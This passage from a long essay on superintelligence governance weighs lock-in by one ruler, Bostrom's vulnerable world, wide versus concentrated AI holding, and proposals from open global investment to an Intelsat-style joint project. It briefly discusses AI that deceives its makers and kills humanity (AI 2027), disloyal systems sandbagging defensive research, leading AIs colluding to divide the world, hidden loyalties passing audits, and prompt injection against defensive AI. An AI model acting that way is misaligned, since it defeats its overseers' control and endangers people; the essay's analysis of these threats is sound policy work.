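The ruler could also change his mind. People disagree about whether power makes a ruler wiser or worse, but as long as the machines obey his latest order, his policies can change whenever he does. Even a small yearly chance that he decides to give up power would grow large over a thousand years. He could prevent this by ordering the machines to ignore any such decision. He would be most tempted to give that order early on, when he still feared his enemies and had the least experience of ruling.

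### Locking in freedom

The same methods could protect a free constitution. Germany's Basic Law forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, but it depends on people to uphold it. AI systems bound to such a constitution could refuse a would-be dictator's orders for centuries, even if most citizens had stopped caring about it. This would partly address Caplan's fear that a democratic world government might turn totalitarian once no free country remained outside it.

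*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion. Until then, nobody knows who will come out ahead, so everyone has some reason to want protection for the losers, but afterwards the winner would have little reason to sign.

The main argument against locking in a constitution is that the people who write it may be wrong. The US Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. In 1861, Congress approved an amendment meant to protect slavery in the states permanently from federal interference, and several states ratified it before the Civil War made it irrelevant. Machines that enforced such a clause perfectly would have left the federal government no legal way to end slavery. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that the dead have no right to govern the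 living, and that every constitution should therefore lapse after 19 years.

A constitution written today could contain errors that its drafters cannot yet recognise. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that AI systems deserve moral consideration and that an oppressive state could deny them any protection. A democratic constitution fixed too early could also deny them protection by permanently classing them as property.

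A more modest approach would lock in only the means of correcting mistakes, such as regular elections, free speech and the right to leave, and ban making anything else permanent. Later generations could then change nearly everything. But the constitution would still have to define who may vote, which could become difficult. If digital minds could vote, someone might decide an election by making a million copies of one the day before.

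## Can powerful AI be widely held without catastrophe?

If rule by one person is too dangerous, the obvious alternative is to let many people hold superintelligent AI, but one of them might use it to destroy civilisation. An authority that could reliably prevent this would have to watch and control everyone else. Some writers therefore fear that humanity will have to choose between destruction and despotism.

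A small number of holders looks safer because each additional holder adds to the risk of catastrophe. If a million holders each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. With five such holders, it is about 0.0005%.

### The vulnerable world

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and inventions cannot be undone. A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but Bostrom imagines a world where one required only glass, metal and a battery. Even if governments there had closed every physics department, curious students would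 still have worked out how to make the bomb, and no police force could have confiscated all the glass.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing highly illegal things, and there is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks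 it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

| Type of vulnerability | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| Type 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to use destructive weapons | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation |
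| Type 2b | Very many people each gain by doing a little damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
| Type 0 | A technology that seems worth using has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Widely held superintelligence could create what "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" calls a Type 1 vulnerability, where a technology is so destructive and easy to use that a few malicious people could devastate civilization. For example, it could design a plague for anyone who asked. Reducing the number of holders would help with that, but a few rivals who feared one another could still be in a Type 2a situation, where powerful actors are able to cause such devastation and have an incentive to do it.

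Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe, although avoiding a few especially dangerous lines of research could help. Changing people's motives would do little against Type 1 dangers. He estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because a technology that lets one person kill a million people might about as easily let one person kill ten million, a hundred million, or everyone. That range covers about four factors of ten, and halving the number of destroyers lowers the danger by only 0.3 of one, or about 7.5% of the range.

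The other two responses are preventive policing good enough to stop almost anyone preparing mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to make every state take part. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "freedom tag", a device everyone wears around the neck. It continuously uploads video and audio, which AI screens for suspicious behaviour, and officers investigate anything the AI flags. He calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

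Mistaken arrests could be a much bigger problem. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, or at least 8,000 people today. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag about eight million innocent people, or 1,000 for every real plotter. Bostrom suggests that after a few cities were destroyed, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for each plotter. Even to meet that standard, the system could wrongly flag at most one innocent person in 10,000.

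Global governance would be necessary because even one state that refused to watch its citizens could shelter someone building a weapon. Bostrom had argued in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) that one decision-maker at the top, a "singleton", could solve problems that many independent powers might never solve. It could end arms races and stop settlers from using up the resources of space as they compete to claim them. If the world set one up early enough, it could also prevent anyone from using a technological breakthrough to dominate the rest. He thought a singleton was more likely than not to form eventually, since human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states.

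A singleton need not have a ruler. Bostrom's examples include a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough people followed it, everyone else would have a selfish reason to join. But if a singleton turned out badly, nobody outside could invade, take in refugees or show a better way to live. Bostrom acknowledges in the later paper that mass surveillance could help despots, and he does not claim that the benefits of either remedy outweigh the dangers.

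### What the calculation omits

The 63% figure assumes that every attempt succeeds. If defences stopped 99% of attempts, the risk would fall to about 1% a year, though that still adds up to about 63% over a century. If they stopped 99.99%, the risk over a century would be about 1%. So defences could make wide ownership safe, but only if they almost never failed.

The calculation also treats each holder's chance of attacking as fixed. Fear of retaliation would lower that chance, except among people willing to die, provided victims could identify their attackers.

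Holders would not act independently either. If a million people ran copies of the same model, and a hidden fault had a one-in-a-million chance each year of setting off every copy at once, the yearly risk would be one in a million, instead of the 63% it would be if each copy had that same chance independently. But if the fault did set them off, no working copies would be left to resist. One attack could also prompt others, as frightened holders tried to strike first.

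The figure for five holders is even less realistic, because it assumes each has the same one-in-a-million chance as everyone else. They would probably be heads of state or companies competing fiercely, and would have much stronger reasons than an ordinary person to attack or seize power. If each had a 1% chance of doing so each year, the risk would be about 5% a year and 99% over a century. The five could also agree to rule everyone else without attacking anyone, which the calculation does not count as a catastrophe.

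### Why Herd expects a balance to fail

Seth Herd, who is guardedly hopeful about rule by one secure person, thinks spreading today's AI widely probably makes the world safer. He objects to spreading AI that can design better AI and new kinds of weapon. Armed citizens can roughly balance one another because a gun gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, but Herd compares self-improving AI to a gun that can turn into a nuclear bomb.

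In Herd's scenario, one owner tells an AI to hide, build factories underground or in space, improve itself, and attack once it has a weapon nobody can stop. The other owners know this is possible, so each has a reason to attack first. Herd likens this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which the first to strike wins and the most ruthless person is most likely to strike. Under past balances of power, people had time to respond to a new weapon, but these owners might face several unfamiliar ones within months.

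A stronger AI could police all the others, but its owner could also use it to conquer them. The alternative is surveillance, which would have to become more intrusive as computers and factories shrank. Herd argues that either way, distributing AI widely would produce the concentrated power it was supposed to avoid.

One reader found a tension in this argument. If whoever attacks first wins, the first person to get such an AI can easily stop anyone else from building one, so there will never be many holders. If stopping rivals is too hard, an attacker can't be sure of winning either. Herd replied that an attack could succeed but be bloody, so decent holders might delay until somebody worse attacked. The reader's point is stronger against conquest than against destruction, because someone who wants to rule has to disable every rival, while someone who wants to kill as many people as possible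 may only have to release a virus.

### Defence without a ruler

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes making attacks harder without giving anyone the power to watch everybody. In *d/acc* (2025), he calls this "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration." "Differential" means speeding up protective technologies more than dangerous ones, which Bostrom had also recommended. Buterin's examples include air filters, sewage monitoring that detects epidemics early, vaccine recipes that any modern hospital could use, and software mathematically proven to work as intended.

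Buterin also makes a political argument. He thinks people can stay free without a strong protector where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland, but where attack is easy he expects a war of all against all and eventually "rule by the strongest". He objects to the freedom tag because the danger often comes from the people at the centre. During the Covid pandemic, for instance, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. Big Think describes Buterin's approach as suited to an age of distrust. In 2025, 17% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time, down from 73% in 1958.

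Buterin writes in *d/acc* that the most compelling objection he found is that superintelligence may be only a few years away, which would leave too little time to build these defences. An intelligence explosion would leave even less time, because one project could get far ahead of everyone else within months.

Buterin defended his approach again in reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which superintelligent AI deceives its makers and kills humanity with biological weapons. He wanted defences that "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that armour is better where it works, but said that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people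 out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. He thought people seldom build defences in advance, and often not even after a disaster.

Another reader noted that in the scenario AI would develop the best defensive technology, so disloyal systems could secretly do that work badly. Tom Davidson thought developers might notice by asking human experts for the fifty most promising defences and comparing their list with the AI's own. Kokotajlo doubted that a missing idea would convince a company's leaders that an AI they trusted was working against them.

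### Open models, markets and the bomb

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the most direct way to spread AI. Buterin argued that individuals need AI that runs on their own machines and is loyal to them, and that hostility to open models becomes riskier if the alternative is one dominant AI. Kokotajlo agreed with the second point, but said that in his scenario nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Outsiders can examine open models for hidden loyalties, and the models keep working if a company or government cuts off access. But a developer cannot recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous, and users can train away its safeguards. Openly releasing the first models that could help almost anyone build a biological weapon would therefore be much worse than releasing today's models.

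Some advocates of wide ownership would rely on competition among AIs instead. People would own many AI systems and spread their wealth across several legal systems, so that no single failure could ruin them. Some AIs would keep part of what they earned for themselves. If they kept a fraction *a* of the returns on human-owned wealth while total wealth grew *G*-fold, the share left in human hands would be

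G^(−a)

If the economy grew a thousandfold and AIs kept 10% of the returns, people would still own half of everything and be 500 times richer than before. If AIs kept 30%, people would own about 13%. The speed of growth would not change these results. Competition might keep the AIs' cut low, because an AI that charged too much would lose business to cheaper ones. But the model depends on AIs continuing to respect human property when people can no longer defend it. Markets also do little about Type 1 dangers, because nobody could collect on a bet that civilisation will end.

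In Mint in September 2026, the Cornell economist Kaushik Basu used the history of nuclear weapons to argue against monopoly. He observed that the United States, the only country to have used atomic bombs in war, did so while it alone had them, and that restraint took hold after the Soviet Union and others acquired the bomb. He suggests that the same may be true of AI, and considers a world tyranny by a few rich owners of AI more realistic than a machine revolt.

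The nuclear precedent is weaker than it looks. America dropped both bombs in the first month of its monopoly, at the end of a world war, and none in the remaining four years, so the monopoly alone does not explain the bombings. Later restraint also depended on what kind of weapons the rivals had. Bostrom notes that American war plans leaned more towards a pre-emptive strike before the mid-1960s, by which time both sides had missiles, especially on submarines, that could survive an attack. An AI that could find every submarine would remove this protection even if the number of nuclear powers stayed the same. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so their record is weak evidence of what a million owners would do.

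### Offence and defence by field

Computer security offers the best evidence so far, because attackers and defenders both already use powerful AI. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared large American technology companies that had early access to the Mythos model through Project Glasswing with Chinese and Russian firms without it. The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

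The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, but the number they exploited did not change. The share fell mainly because a smaller proportion of the flaws were already under attack when the companies disclosed them. The main danger in publishing the additional flaws was that attackers would use them, and they do not seem to have done so.

These results support giving defenders a head start more than giving everyone the same model at once. Open-weight models have recently been about four months behind the best closed ones, so a head start may not last much longer than that. Many organisations take longer than that to update their software. A head start also leaves some defenders out. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) discusses countries whose enemies attack with frontier AI but whose own defenders can't get it because of high prices, poor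 infrastructure or another state's export rules.

Other work is less encouraging about cyber defence. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) cites recent research suggesting that AI agents will help attackers more than defenders. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes a study of attackers who disguise new flaws as repairs to a program. Attacking cost about a thousandth as much as defending, and automated defences caught only about 62% of attempts. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Defensive AI might restore the balance in the long run, but attackers can trick it, for instance by hiding instructions in the text it reads.

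Defenders have one lasting advantage in software. Once they find and fix a flaw, they can send the fix to every copy of the program within hours, and attackers can no longer use the flaw against anyone who installs the fix. If AI eventually found nearly all the flaws in a program before its release, wide access to hacking tools would matter much less.

Defences against a new disease can't be rolled out as quickly as a software update. Scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine that December. AI might shorten the design stage, but factories would still have to make billions of doses and people would have to agree to take them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it, though one study is thin evidence for so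 important a question. The report also warns that defensive research can help attackers. For example, criminals can use a tool for finding software flaws to work out where to attack.

Buterin proposes preparing defences that work against almost any airborne disease. If each infected person would normally infect three others, the outbreak will shrink once precautions bring that number below one. Filters that halved transmission would reduce it to 1.5. If masks and staying at home then prevented 40% of the remaining infections, it would fall to 0.9. These defences wouldn't require anyone to identify who made the virus or to watch people in their homes. But filters would do nothing against a disease that insects carry, and an attacker might release several viruses at once.

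Defence has to succeed in every field, because an attacker can choose the weakest one. Bostrom suspects there may never be adequate protection against nuclear explosions, for instance, so the world's safety from them still depends on how hard it is to get the materials. Effective defences against software attacks would therefore not be enough to make superintelligence safe to give to everyone.

### Between everyone and one

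One compromise is to make most AI widely available but restrict a few dangerous uses. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely watched companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a synthesis machine. A would-be killer might then get an AI to design a virus but have no way to make it. Laboratories could also screen their staff. Such limits interfere with few people's lives, but they work only if someone has foreseen the danger and the attack requires something scarce.

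Another option is for a handful of companies or governments to hold powerful AI. In the discussion of *AI 2027*, Davidson argued that a trustworthy AI six months behind an untrustworthy one might still protect people, because an attacker would need years to build factories and weapons. He saw this as a reason not to merge all AI companies into one project. Kokotajlo thought six months was probably too far behind and would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. His colleague Lukas Finnveden warned that if none of the leading AIs were loyal to people, they might join forces and divide the world among themselves. Herd thinks a few governments with superintelligence could coexist for a time, but not indefinitely. If five holders each had a 0.1% chance of starting a catastrophic war each year, the risk over a century would be about 39%.

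Buterin also wants to give defences more time to develop. He suggests making people legally liable for harm their AI does, and making computer owners liable if an AI hijacks their poorly protected machines to cause a disaster. He admits that liability would not restrain armies. His stronger proposal is a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. A company able to run the equivalent of 20 million researchers could then run only 200,000 to 2 million. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permit each week. The same permit would cover every chip, so the signatories could not switch off one country's machines and leave their own running.

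A state that could make its own chips might leave out the lock, and even a successful pause would not last. Buterin expects that a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do five years earlier. That forecast may be too fast. The computing power needed for a given level of performance has been falling about threefold a year, or 243-fold over five years. At that rate, a job that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years, which is too many for a laptop but few enough for thousands of companies.

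If smaller and smaller machines became dangerous, some monitoring would be hard to avoid, but it might not have to expose everyone's lives. Cryptographers have developed zero-knowledge proofs, which let one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A data centre's owner might use one to prove that it had not trained a forbidden kind of model, without showing what it had trained. Herd raises the possibility that AI systems open to public inspection could answer narrow security questions and keep everything else secret, with no single body holding all the keys.

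Nobody has built such a system on a large scale. Inspectors would still have to find any computers that owners had hidden, because a proof about a computer's records only helps if they know the computer exists. Somebody would also have to decide which searches to allow. That decision would need as much protection as the data, because a government that could search privately for people making viruses could use the same system to search for people planning a protest.

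## Should companies, one state, an alliance or a world body control superintelligence?

Someone would have to own the chips that a superintelligence ran on, hold the copies of the model and decide who could use it. Writers have proposed six main arrangements, ranging from private companies under ordinary law to a treaty that stops anyone from building superintelligence. All six leave a serious danger in place. A reckless race is more likely with many developers, but a single person could take control more easily if there were only one. As of December 2026, private companies are still in charge, under light government supervision, and the United States and China have only begun to talk.

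### What a good arrangement would do

People who disagree about politics might still agree on how superintelligence should change their priorities. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) therefore looks for features of a world with superintelligence that would give nearly everyone a reason to care more about certain things, instead of defending one ideology. It calls this a "vector field" approach because it gives a direction to move in from many different starting points. The approach produces twelve criteria in four groups: efficiency, allocation, population and process.

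An efficient arrangement should bring safe superintelligence and its benefits reasonably soon, avoid political chaos and encourage developers to use the best safety techniques. It should also enable someone to stabilise the world if rivalry were about to cause a catastrophe. Doing so might require intensive surveillance or a singleton, a single decision-making body at the highest level of world order.

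How the benefits of superintelligence are distributed matters more than usual because everyone would share the risk. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but could die if it went wrong, and who should therefore get some of the benefits if it goes well. Great wealth would also make generosity easier to afford. Paying $40,000 a year to each of the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 would cost about $304 trillion. For that to be only 5% of world output, the economy would have to be 50 to 75 times larger than in 2017, which takes about six doublings. It would then matter less whether the richest gave away 1% or 10% than whether they gave anything. Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

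Money can't easily make up for a loss of power. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling nobody's. The paper therefore counts unnecessary concentration of wealth and influence against an arrangement.

The population criteria concern digital minds, which people might mistreat or multiply to win elections. Under the process criteria, whoever governs should be wise, understand the technology, act quickly and adapt old rules to new conditions. Rules about consent might need adapting. If an AI could talk almost anyone into almost any deal, a signature would no longer show that the deal was fair, and a government negotiating with the AI's owner would need an adviser as capable as the AI.

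Some of these aims conflict. Anyone strong enough to stabilise the world in a crisis could also take it over, and quick decisions leave less time to consult people. The paper does not say how to weigh one criterion against another. Some of the criteria also demand little of a ruler. Bostrom and colleagues note that a single all-powerful actor who was only slightly generous could satisfy the criterion of epsilon-magnanimity.

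| Arrangement | Who decides | Who holds the chips and the model | Who benefits | How it could break down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies under law | Directors, within limits set by legislators | Several companies | Shareholders, customers and the home country's treasury | A company captures its government |
| Open Global Investment | Shareholders worldwide, under the host country's rules | One or more companies | Anyone who owns shares | The host country seizes the company |
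| National project | The head of state and, in a democracy, the legislature | The state and its contractors | Citizens first, allies by agreement | The leader or the project's director uses it to seize power |
| Coalition of democracies | Member governments, with the United States dominant | Mostly American companies or agencies | Members, then countries that accept their terms | The leading member stops sharing |
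| Joint international project | Member states, often by weighted vote | The project, at sites in several countries | Members, perhaps with a share for everyone | A member seizes a site or steals the model |
| Treaty not to build it | The signatories | Nobody has a superintelligence, and inspectors watch the chips | Everyone avoids the risk but forgoes the gains | A signatory builds it in secret or withdraws |

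The choice between one project and several depends partly on how likely each project is to cause a catastrophic accident and how likely the head of a single project is to seize power, with no rival to stop him. Both probabilities are unknown. If each project has an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophic accident, six projects have about a 17% chance of causing at least one. A single project reduces this to 3% but adds the risk that its head seizes power. If the chance of that is 5%, the total risk is about 8%, and one project is safer. If it is 20%, the total is about 22%, and six projects are safer, assuming that they would prevent one another from taking over.

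### Companies under law

Shareholders elect a company's directors, although some founders hold special shares that let them outvote everyone else. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, owns about an eighth of Meta but controls most of its votes. Other people can influence a company only as customers or employees, or through the law. Its home government can tax its profits, but people abroad who own no shares have no claim on them. Under a 2020 proposal called the Windfall Clause, companies would promise to give away a rising share of their profits if those profits ever reached a set fraction of world output. Companies give up little by promising this while nobody knows which of them will earn that much. But a company powerful enough to ignore the courts could break its promise.

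Competition is the main reason not to leave superintelligence to companies, because any company that slows down for safety may lose to the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that capabilities had to advance slowly enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and then cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step. According to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026), Amodei said that the companies could not coordinate unless the US government exempted them from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered two days later that each company could start on its own and would need the government's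 help mainly with international coordination.

A company acting alone can let in evaluators without giving up its lead, but slowing down puts it at a much greater disadvantage if others don't. If six companies promised to slow down and each had an independent 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all six would keep it would be only about 53%. Knowing this, each company would be more tempted to break its promise first.

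On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a more modest agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control under the Accord. Each company monitors its models for dangerous behaviour such as hacking, has an internal team check the monitoring, brings in outside auditors, and has an independent board committee review the results and make sure problems are fixed. The Accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement, though President Trump called it "morally binding". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to have their internal teams and auditors in place by the end of the year. They will aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027.

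The companies are mostly supervising themselves. In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and, as Gizmodo reported, chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the Force will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around the start of February. Andrew Ferguson, one of its vice chairs, also heads the Federal Trade Commission and is investigating several leading AI companies. Baker Botts notes that he has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win rules that keep out competitors. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the AI Responsibility Accord legally binding.

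An auditor has a reason not to offend a company that pays it. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, and Andersen approved accounts that hid the company's debts. The Accord's controls are also meant to catch models that misbehave, so a model that faithfully helped its developer's chief executive take over the government might pass every test unless the auditors looked for hidden loyalties.

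In posts on 14 September, Altman named a loss of human control and too much concentration of power as two ways that AI could go very badly. The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way* quotes him as saying the results could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used such an AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. He added that a single country could also gain too much power.

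Altman returned to the subject in an interview with Politico's Decoded newsletter, published by early October. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on AI's future* reports that he said he understood but rejected the view that the technology is so dangerous that "a single lab in San Francisco should have it". According to a condensed Chinese version, Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), he warned against concentrating power in the name of safety. He supports testing and limits for frontier models but opposes licensing for models one or two generations behind.

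This position suits OpenAI, which makes money by selling AI widely. Competition does restrain a company that plots to seize power, but only while its rivals have comparable AI.

### Selling shares to the world

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more private companies develop artificial general intelligence and encourage investors from many countries to buy shares. The host government would set safety rules, and the companies would have stronger internal governance and protection against expropriation. Governments could add any international agreements they managed to reach. Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo", or at least something the status quo partly resembles, and says he does not have great confidence in it.

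The main advantage of open global investment is that most of the necessary institutions already exist. Bostrom considers the model robust because people have long experience with property rights and little with newly invented forms of world government, as *open global investment comparisons and critique* explains. Both individuals and foreign governments could buy shares. A government with a large stake would profit from the company's success, so it would have less reason to start a rival project or sabotage the company's data centres.

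But votes would go to people with money. The poorer half of the world's population owns about 2% of the world's wealth, and the richest tenth owns about three-quarters. If everyone invested the same fraction of their wealth, the poorer half would get about 2% of the votes and profits. Even a small share of a vastly larger economy might make them rich, but they would have almost no influence. People with no savings would have no shares. Governments could buy shares for their citizens, but many poor countries could afford very few.

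All foreign shareholders would also depend on the host country to respect their rights. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, which shows that a state can lose access to its property abroad once a conflict becomes serious enough. The United States could likewise cancel Chinese shareholders' votes in an American AI company if it decided that national security required it.

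Bostrom admits his model is very imperfect but thinks it would be more inclusive and practical than well-known alternatives, especially if AI advances quickly. His argument works well for the years before superintelligence, when the host country still wants foreign money and chipmaking machines. Once the country had superintelligence, it might need neither, and it would have much less to lose by breaking its promises to shareholders.

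### One national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would have to take charge. He expected a government project to begin by 2027 or 2028. He thought no start-up could keep superintelligence safe from foreign spies, and no government would leave such a powerful technology to a private chief executive. AI companies might work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed do, with the main researchers at a secure site. Close allies would take part, and other countries could share the peaceful benefits if they agreed to limits.

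An American national project could act quickly, and it could pause for safety without losing to a domestic rival. It could still lose to China, so the race would continue. The project would also increase the risk of concentrated power, because a head of state or project director would need to control only one organisation to control superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner thinks this is still better than trusting a company, because a democratic government has courts, elections and an established chain of command. But these checks may not work well in secret, judging by the Manhattan Project. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, yet most members of Congress voted for its funding without knowing what it was for. Harry Truman received a full briefing only about two weeks after he became president in April 1945.

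In a 2024 essay, Forethought's researchers leaned against a single Western project, largely because it would concentrate power. They were unsure whether it would improve security or slow the race. One project might be easier to guard than several, but starting it might persuade China to launch its own.

The US government has become more involved in AI without merging the leading companies. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project in his order. It uses the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data to build AI tools for research, but does not put frontier developers under government command. The government also acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 without taking a board seat. A similar stake in an AI company would give the public some of the profits but very little control.

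### A coalition that leads and then shares

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a lead in AI by securing its chip supplies, developing AI quickly and limiting its adversaries' access to chips. It would then use AI to gain military superiority, while offering the technology's benefits to any country that supported its strategy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and might eventually prefer to accept the offer.

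Amodei did not specify how the alliance's members would vote. The United States would have most of the leading companies and chips, and its partners' influence would depend on what it still needed from them. The Netherlands, for instance, could withhold ASML's chipmaking machines, but that influence might not last once superintelligence could design replacements.

Britain's experience with the atomic bomb shows that a junior partner can be shut out. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. The agreement was so secret that few members of Congress knew about it when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which barred the United States from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. A country shut out of a coalition during an intelligence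 explosion might not have six years to catch up.

The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called the entente a delusion. He argued that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, so winning the race would not put the democracies in charge. China would also have a strong reason to race or resort to sabotage if it expected the coalition to use AI for military superiority. Amodei argues that autocracies will develop powerful AI anyway, and that a lead would give democracies some time to be careful. But a coalition four months ahead can pause for at most four months before losing its lead, unless its rivals pause too.

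Amodei has since written more about dangers within the coalition. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argued that democracies need limits on how they use AI against their own citizens, and he included AI companies among those that might seize power. According to Infobae, he told CBS in September that it had always been strange for a private company to build this technology, and that he would accept some form of joint governance by democratic governments. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported slowing down, provided that a handful of entities could not control the process. He wanted broad representation of countries, fields and universities.

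### A joint project with weighted votes

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought use Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites, as a model for an international AI project. Intelsat is encouraging because the United States had a large technological lead in the 1960s but still agreed to share ownership and decision-making.

Under Intelsat's interim agreement of 1964, members voted in proportion to their investment. The United States had 61% of the votes, Western Europe 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia together 8.5%. Important decisions required 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, or 73.5%. The United States could block any such decision, but to pass one it needed at least one European country, because even with Canada, Japan and Australia it had only 69.5%.

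Permanent rules, which took effect in 1973, gave the other members more power. No member could cast more than 40% of the votes. A decision required either four governors with two-thirds of the votes between them, or all but three of the governors, however many votes they had. The United States therefore could not stop a decision that nearly every other governor supported. Groups of small countries could also share a governor.

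The American government accepted these terms partly because a global network needed ground stations and telephone systems that other countries controlled. Countries with essential parts of the chip supply chain have similar influence now.

In MacAskill's version for AI, countries would vote in proportion to their equity, and each country with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board. If countries invested in proportion to their economies, no African country would reach that threshold. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gives each member state one vote however much it pays. Worldwide, that rule would also be very unequal, because the 97 least populous members of the United Nations would have a majority of the votes but fewer than 5% of the world's people.

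International projects also take a long time to set up. In 1962, Congress passed the law that led to Intelsat. The interim agreement followed two years later, and the permanent rules came into force almost nine years after that. Seven partners signed the agreement for ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, in 2006 and hoped to start it up in about ten years. They now expect research to begin in 2034. If superintelligence is three years away, members of a joint AI project might have time for an interim agreement but not for the fairer rules that are supposed to follow.

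Intelsat also did not face the hardest problem, because no member could have used its satellites to conquer the others. Voting rules alone would not stop a member of an AI project from seizing the data centres on its territory. American officials had tried to solve a similar problem in 1946.

### The plan for the atomic bomb

The Acheson–Lilienthal report, which a committee prepared for the American government in March 1946, recommended a world authority that would control uranium mines and run all dangerous nuclear plants itself. Inspection alone seemed too weak, because a country could quickly switch a permitted plant to making bombs. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that a government that seized those on its own territory would alert the others without gaining a lasting advantage over them.

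An AI project could spread its chips in the same way. If five countries each hosted a fifth of them, a country that seized its share would face four others that together had four times as much computing power. But that country might get a complete copy of the model, which its engineers could improve in secret. To prevent this, the project could encrypt the model so that it would run only with keys from several countries. The project would also have to protect the model while it was running, when an attacker might be able to read it from the chips' memory.

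The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added a provision that no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy atomic bombs first. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949.

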